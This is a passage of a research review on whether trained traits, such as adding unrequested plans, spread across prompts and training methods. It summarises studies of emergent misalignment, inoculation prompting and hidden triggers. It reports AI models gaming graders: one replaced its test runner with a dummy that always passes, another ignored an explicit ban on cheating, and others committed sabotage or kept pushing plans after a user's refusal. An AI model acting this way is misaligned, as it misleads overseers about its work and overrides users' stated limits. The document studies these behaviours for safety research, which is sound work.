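The theory also suggests a way to keep a habit from spreading. In a method they call persona-preserving regularisation, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever the model's answers under the default prompt moved away from its original ones. The table shows how often the models mentioned goblins after training under "You are a helpful assistant".

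| Model | Training | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | With the penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With the penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty applied only to the default prompt, yet it kept the habit from spreading to prompts not used in training. This is probably the strongest evidence for a shared component. In a reinforcement learning experiment on coding problems with a flawed grader, ordinary training produced reward hacking in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2%. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2% with the penalty and to 45.4% without it.

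All of this concerns system prompts. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the theory extends to contexts that build up over several turns or come from a document, and an agent's context does both. The email experiment suggests some caution. The theory would predict that character training on ordinary chat spreads widely, because it should be close to the default persona, but most of the recognisable persona disappeared from the agent's emails. Both results can be right if a tool-using task differs from chat in ways that a change of system prompt doesn't capture.

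OpenAI's goblin case shows another problem, which is how to measure narrowness. Measured as a difference in percentage points, the Nerdy habit of mentioning goblins would look very narrow, because other replies so rarely mentioned them. OpenAI was worried by the proportional rise. A company with hundreds of millions of conversations has good reason to care when a small rate doubles, so a study of transfer should report both the difference in percentage points and the proportional change.

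### Which other traits come along

A related theory from Anthropic researchers concerns which traits change together, rather than which prompts they appear under. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. On their theory, training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in other ways too.

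Marks and colleagues' main evidence is a set of results in which narrow training had unexpectedly broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was the same. They argue that someone who inserts flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is just following instructions.

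The mandate matters in training for the same reason. Example conversations with nine-step plans that the user requested teach the model to follow instructions, while the same plans in reply to "Shorten this email" teach it something about the Assistant's character, though it is less clear what. A pushy salesperson might reply that way, and would bring the plan up again after a refusal. A conscientious colleague might also reply that way, but would drop the plan once refused. The theory's prediction about persistence therefore depends on which character the model infers, and we have no independent way of knowing that in advance.

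A little evidence bears on the conscientious reading. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reports that strengthening an internal feature associated with conscientiousness mainly improved a model's ability to maintain goals, comply with norms and control itself. Goal persistence and restraint might therefore rise together. However, the psychological definition of conscientiousness already includes goal-directedness, planning and impulse control, so some of that overlap follows from the definition.

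The goblin metaphors fit the theory only in part. The Nerdy prompt called for playful language, so under the theory a playful metaphor should have been weak evidence about the Assistant's general character, and the habit should have stayed mostly under that prompt. In absolute terms, it did. But the prompt never called for goblins specifically, and the recycled training data could have spread them regardless of what character the model inferred.

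Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and it may be weakest for agents. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, loosely defines personas as "collections of correlated propensities" and concedes that strong enough optimisation might produce certain propensities regardless of persona. One commenter argues that large amounts of reinforcement learning on agentic tasks already push models beyond simulating characters. If so, an agent's overeagerness could come from its task training, and changing its chat personality might do little to reduce it.

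### What a direct test would need

These experiments first need a model that reliably has the trait. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) sets three criteria: the model should show the behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and not produce obviously unnatural output in ordinary use. Keeping general abilities matters a lot here, because a model that has become worse at using tools would get less done as an agent and therefore overstep less.

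The trait should also be specific. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) classes "goal-oriented" and "autonomous" among traits that are close to models' default behaviour and leave little room for steering, so training a model to be more goal-oriented in general may change very little. The model could instead be trained to add a plan when the user asked for a small edit, and to mention the plan again after the user refuses it, which are behaviours a tester can count.

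A control model should be trained in the same way, but on examples without plans. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter that was meant to leave personality unchanged, but it changed how often the model wrongly apologised almost as much as their agreeableness adapter did. If they had compared the trained model only with the original, they would have attributed such side effects to the trait.

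Next, the tasks have to match. The email experiment compared answers to general chat messages with emails written for a task, so the work changed along with the setting. A better test would give both models the same request in every setting:

| Setting | The user's request | An example of excess |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Shorten this pasted email | Adds an outreach plan |
| Writing app with a system prompt | Shorten this pasted email | Adds an outreach plan |
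| Agent with access to files and mail | Shorten the email in this draft | Saves a plan as a new file, or writes to other firms |

One rubric should cover all three rows. The judge could count each aim the user hadn't asked for, whether the model wrote about it or acted on it, and record which it did. Otherwise an agent that creates a file without mentioning it would seem more restrained than a chatbot that describes the same plan.

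If $E$ is the share of tasks with at least one new aim, the proportion of the trained effect that carries over is

$$T = \frac{E_{\text{agent}}^{\text{trained}} - E_{\text{agent}}^{\text{control}}}{E_{\text{chat}}^{\text{trained}} - E_{\text{chat}}^{\text{control}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training raises the rate from 20% to 60% in chat and from 8% to 18% in the agent. $T$ is 10/40, so a quarter of the effect carried over. But transfer looks strong when measured as ratios, because the rate tripled in chat and more than doubled in the agent. The tester should therefore publish all four rates. Testing each model on about 175 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting the agent's rise at the usual 5% significance level.

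If the trait does weaken in the agent, the tester could look for the cause by starting the email task in plain chat and adding a long system prompt, then a strict output format, then tools, running both models at each step. Work published by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measured how 12 features of the environment affected the behaviour of 23 models, and found that features without strategic importance explained about as much of the behaviour as features with it.

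The subject matter of the training examples should vary too, because a model trained only on emails might learn a rule that applies only to emails. A commenter on *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* suggests a design for reward hacking that would adapt well to excessive goal-directedness. A researcher would take a model that cheats in every programming language, train it to be honest using only Python examples, or examples with no programming at all, and then test it in TypeScript. To study excessive goal-directedness, the researcher could take an overeager agent, train it in chat to stay within the scope of small writing requests, and then test whether it also stays within scope when asked to tidy a folder.

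## Training experiments: does the method decide how far a trait spreads

A developer could use imitation, preference training or reinforcement learning to give a model the habit of adding unrequested plans, or could tell it to add them in a system prompt. If one method spread the habit much further than the others, companies could reduce excessive goal-directedness by avoiding that method, and results from one method would be poor evidence about another.

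We found no study that taught a model the same trait by all four methods. The closest comparison concerns skills. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B on maths alone, some by reinforcement learning and some by imitation. The reinforcement learning copies generalised well to other domains, while the imitation copies often lost general abilities. So the method can affect how far training generalises even when the subject is the same. This result may not apply to traits, because a model can get better at planning without becoming more inclined to plan unasked. Most studies of traits also differ in their data and models as well as their methods, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the method.

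### Imitation follows a line

The insecure-code models that Marks and colleagues discuss learned by imitation. They are an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues argue that researchers need to be able to predict when and why this will happen.

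Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that a simple formula predicts much of the spread from one topic to another. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using imitation only. Some training examples gave unsafe advice, such as telling a new skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. Others were sycophantic. Each model learned the trait from one topic, such as medicine, and an LLM judge then measured how often its replies showed the trait on that topic and on others. The two rates roughly fit

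$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{outside}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{inside}})$$

The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. On this scale, the results for a pair of topics fall near a straight line with intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$.

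Suppose the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −1.5. A model that shows the trait in 84% of replies on the training topic is at position 1, so its predicted position on other topics is −1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = −0.7, or a rate of about 24%. A model that shows it in 50% of replies is at position 0, so its predicted position on other topics is −1.5, or about 7%. The table adds a second invented line with the same intercept and half the slope.

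| Rate on the training topic | Rate on another topic, slope 0.8 | Rate on another topic, slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 84% | 24% | 14% |
| 95% | 43% | 20% |

For 14 pairs of topics, a single line fitted to all five models accounted for at least 90% of the variation. Most training choices moved a model along the line without changing the line. These included the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model), the length of training, and weight decay, which keeps the model's weights small. Training a small adapter instead of the whole model also made little difference. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for unsafe advice varied by at most 0.13 across these adapter and weight decay settings. A developer who adjusts only these settings can therefore reduce the spread mainly by teaching less of the trait.

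Changing which layers of the model could learn did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home-repair advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. As the table shows, a lower slope with the same intercept reduces the spread only if the model shows the trait in more than half of its replies on the training topic. The real lines also have different intercepts, but the researchers still found that training the later layers reduced the spread once a model had learned the behaviour well.

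The choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which was about as common on new topics as on the training topic. Unrequested plans might spread in the same way, since they too look like an attempt to please. But in the published examples of sycophancy, users all give their name and then state a mistaken belief. If the test questions on other topics used the same format, the models had to extend the habit to a new subject but not to a new kind of request. Going from shortening emails to planning a holiday would be a bigger change.

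The line also applies less consistently across models than the 14 fits suggest. When the researchers left one model out and predicted its results from the others, the median share of variation explained was 94% for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. For one pair of topics, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. A company would therefore need to test its own model before relying on the formula.

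Stopping training early may be a better remedy than the line implies. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that emergent misalignment appears after a model has nearly finished learning its main task. Early stopping eliminated the misalignment while keeping 93% of task performance on average. By contrast, on the invented line with slope 0.8, cutting the rate on the training topic from 95% to 84% would leave a rate of 24% on other topics.

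The two findings may be compatible because Mukherjee and colleagues tested related kinds of advice, while Schreiber and Goldstein studied misalignment in unrelated domains. If the intercept were −3 instead of −1.5, the same cut would lower the outside rate from about 5% to about 1%, and a small test could easily find no cases at that rate. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment was harder to separate from the task when the training and test domains were close in meaning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that misalignment after narrow imitation training depends strongly on how close a prompt is to the training data in the model's internal representations.

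### Reinforcement learning gives conflicting results

In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player gains most in a round by defecting while the other cooperates, so training against a cooperative opponent taught the model to defect. The researchers then tested it with the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split a sum with another, and with a measure of concern for other people's outcomes and a narcissism questionnaire. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

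So reinforcement learning on a narrow task can change behaviour outside it. But all of these tests measure self-interest fairly directly, which the training rewarded. They don't show whether the model would also pursue its own aims while helping someone with an email.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found much less spread. They were following up researcher Ajeya Cotra's concern that intense reinforcement learning could make powerful models deeply goal-oriented and give them the wrong goals. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a varied set of coding tasks that a model could pass by reward hacking. Nobody told the models that the cheats existed, but both found them. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. It also learned to replace the program that ran its tests with a dummy that always reported success.

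After training, both models cheated more often on new tasks, including some unlike those in training. However, they showed almost no broader misalignment. They gave normal answers to the standard questions used to test for emergent misalignment, and GPT-OSS's Petri scores did not change significantly. Scores on six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors stayed near zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed both before and after training.

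This conflicts with the results of MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose reward-hacking models went on to commit sabotage. Yudelson and Ivanov place AISI's attempt to reproduce those results in between, with consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment. The choice of models probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because Kimi and GPT-OSS both became broadly misaligned after imitation training. But the imitation data was modelled on the insecure-code experiment, while the reinforcement learning used other tasks, so the data differed as well as the method.

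Yudelson and Ivanov suggest another possible explanation. MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained their models on documents describing the hacks, which could have led the models to associate hacking with a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their own reinforcement learning may have been too weak, and Kimi was particularly hard to train.

Yudelson and Ivanov found that, on new tasks, their trained models often tried the first cheat they thought of and then stopped, even when a little more searching would have found one that worked. They conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a strong drive for reward. This is weak, indirect evidence against the idea that rewarding success automatically makes a model pursue a goal relentlessly. However, the training included a slight length penalty, which may have discouraged the models from exploring.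 The tests also involved obstacles, whereas the email assistant persists after a refusal.

In another version, the researchers added a prompt during training that strictly forbade cheating. The models cheated less at first but soon resumed, and they never mentioned the instruction in the transcripts. They had learned from the reward to ignore an explicit limit, yet this too caused no wider misalignment. An assistant rewarded for finished projects could learn to ignore a request like "just the email, please" and still do well on general safety tests.

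#### Changing only the reward

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the reward affects how far a trait spreads. The OpenAI team replaced 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations they had written to test 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, avoiding unnecessary risk and staying open to redirection. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard data alone.

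The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 evaluations and got significantly worse on three. To find out whether the conversations or the reward had caused this, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The training method was also the same, so the difference must come from what the training rewarded.

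The researchers also trained a model whose special conversations were all about health. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its score for avoiding one kind of reward hacking in code rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This result is more encouraging than the earlier report that safety training on chat-style prompts helped less with agentic tasks. Teaching an assistant restraint in conversation might bring some benefit when the assistant uses tools. But OpenAI was evaluating its own method, partly with internal tests, and didn't report on unrequested plans or persistence after a refusal.

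Earlier training can also change how far a trait spreads through imitation. When Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to imitate bad medical advice, a general alignment score fell by 0.36 in a model that had received no reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 in one that had already been trained on beneficial traits. Because the first model had received no reinforcement learning of any kind, the protection may not be specific to the beneficial traits.

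### Character training and prompting

*Side Effects of Character Training* compares models trained to have a trait with models prompted to have it. It uses 11 of the Qwen-2.5-7B personas released by Maiya and colleagues, whose models also appeared in the email experiment. Each persona has a "constitution", a list of 10 to 15 statements describing a trait such as humour, sarcasm or sycophancy.

Maiya and colleagues first used preference training. A stronger model that could see the constitution wrote the preferred replies, and the original Qwen model wrote the rejected ones. They then used imitation training on the new model's reflections on its character and its conversations with itself. For the prompted versions, they put the same constitution in the original model's system prompt.

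All the models responded to a set of moral dilemmas, and other models judged which of two responses better fitted each constitution. The results are Elo scores, where a gain of 400 points means a tenfold increase in the underlying score. Training usually worked, and models gained an average of 156 points on the trait they were trained for. It also had side effects, as the model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned.

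Prompting was very effective at making the model sarcastic, but the prompted models did not show this link between sarcasm and misalignment. Judges saw the prompted replies as an obvious performance, with exaggeration and mock enthusiasm. The trained model's replies contained more quietly harmful language, which suggests that training changed more than the tone. However, some of the tested models also served as judges, and misaligned models may be poor judges of misalignment.

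*Side Effects of Character Training* describes the side effects of prompting as somewhat stronger overall than those of training. However, training on any trait except goodness lowered the model's goodness score, while several prompts raised it. Prompts were less reliable at producing the intended trait. Training in the "mathematical" persona raised that trait's score by 223 points, but the equivalent prompt lowered it by 26. A study that prompts a model to be goal-directed could therefore get quite different results from one that trains it, both in the strength of the trait and in its side effects.

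The researchers also combined training and prompting for three traits. Differences in training explained 78.5% of the variation in scores, and differences in the prompt explained the rest. A prompt to be loving undid most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour, but prompts barely affected the model trained to be loving. A product's system prompt could also hide an assistant's tendency to overstep, so researchers should test the model without that prompt too.

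Preference training seems to have produced much of the gain. In the loving model, most of the rise in the loving score appeared during that stage, which also lowered the goodness score. The imitation stage then raised the loving score further. These results don't show which method spreads a trait more, because imitation always came second and used different data.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

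Suppose a company has thousands of expertly edited emails to train on, but many of the replies also contain unrequested outreach plans. To teach the model the editing without the planning, the company could try inoculation prompting, a method introduced in *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) that takes little effort. The company would add a system prompt during training, such as "You always add a plan nobody asked for", and remove it afterwards.

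Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capitals. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompt, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They also trained models on insecure code, reward hacking and odd tastes in art and music, each of which normally caused emergent misalignment. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment in all three cases, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

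Their explanation is that the prompt makes the unwanted trait, speaking Spanish, less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. A similar prompt that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour didn't have this effect. This also fits the Persona Hierarchy Model, which predicts that habits spread less when the model is trained under a prompt far from its default persona.

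A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), has an example closer to the email problem. Its training favoured replies that were both playful and brief. When the training prompt asked for brevity, the model kept nearly all of the playfulness but learned almost none of the brevity. A prompt works better as an inoculation the more strongly it brings out a trait in the original model, but it can also bring out the trait too strongly. In one case of this "overinoculation", the theory predicted that training would push the model away from the trait. An overinoculated assistant might not even mention a missing meeting date.

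*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to bring out harmful traits at all, perhaps because the original models refused. This should be less of a problem with outreach plans, since most assistants will write them when told to.

#### Traits that return under certain prompts

More seriously, inoculation may hide a trait without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) inoculated GPT-4.1 with the same "malicious, evil" prompt while training it on insecure code. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

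Even a prompt that means the opposite of the training prompt can bring a trait back. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies to questions in the format used for those answers. They then trained ten copies with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of these said they were Hitler in at most 1% of replies. Under the training prompt, the nine successfully inoculated copies did so almost every time. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led to substantial rates of replies claiming to be Hitler.

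The results varied a lot between copies, and a different inoculation prompt worked much better, with the persona returning only under very similar prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt recovers more of the suppressed behaviour when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the inoculation prompt, which offers a way to predict some of these failures. If the same thing happened with plans, a business that wrote "Never add unrequested plans" in its system prompt could bring them back.

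Diluting the bad examples can hide a trait too. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat, it seemed well behaved under normal testing, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them in a code format. Training on good chat after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 of these chat examples, the rate with the code-format prompt was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it.

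Whether a model learns from its own replies also matters. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, while imitation often uses text from elsewhere. To reproduce this difference without changing the basic method, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by Qwen3-32B. Both versions used an inoculation prompt during training. When the researchers restored that prompt for testing, about 12% of answers were misaligned after training on the model's own replies, compared with about 22% after training on Qwen's. Training on a model's own replies also substantially reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Part of any difference between imitation and reinforcement learning could therefore come from who wrote the training text.

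### Applying the results to unrequested plans

The specific rates and slopes in these studies probably don't apply to excessive goal-directedness. Insecure code and dangerous medical advice suggest a bad character and go against most models' earlier training. Adding an outreach plan looks helpful, so training a model to do it may have little effect on misalignment test results, but the habit may spread easily to other helpful tasks. The imitation studies also mostly scored single replies, so they provide little evidence about persistence.

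The need to measure how strongly a model learned the trait does carry over, because comparing models that learned a habit to different degrees can make one method seem to spread it further. Suppose that, after imitation training, an assistant adds plans to 84% of emails and 24% of other tasks. After reinforcement learning, the rates are 50% and 7%. Both results lie on the invented line with slope 0.8, so the second assistant may add fewer plans to other tasks because it learned the habit less strongly, rather than because reinforcement learning keeps the habit narrower.

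A fair test would therefore train several copies of the same model by each method, stopping at different strengths of the trait, and compare how far the trait spreads at each strength. All the copies should use the same requests. The imitation copies would learn from replies with plans, and the preference copies from pairs in which the reply with a plan is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, a judge would reward the model for adding a plan. For prompting, the tester could vary how forcefully the system prompt asks for plans.

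Some of the imitation copies should learn from replies that the model wrote itself, so that the tester can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the text's source. The tester should also include prompts that resemble the training data and prompts that forbid plans. Each conversation should continue after the user refuses a plan, and persistence should be reported separately, since a method might make the model offer plans more widely without making it bring them up again after a refusal.
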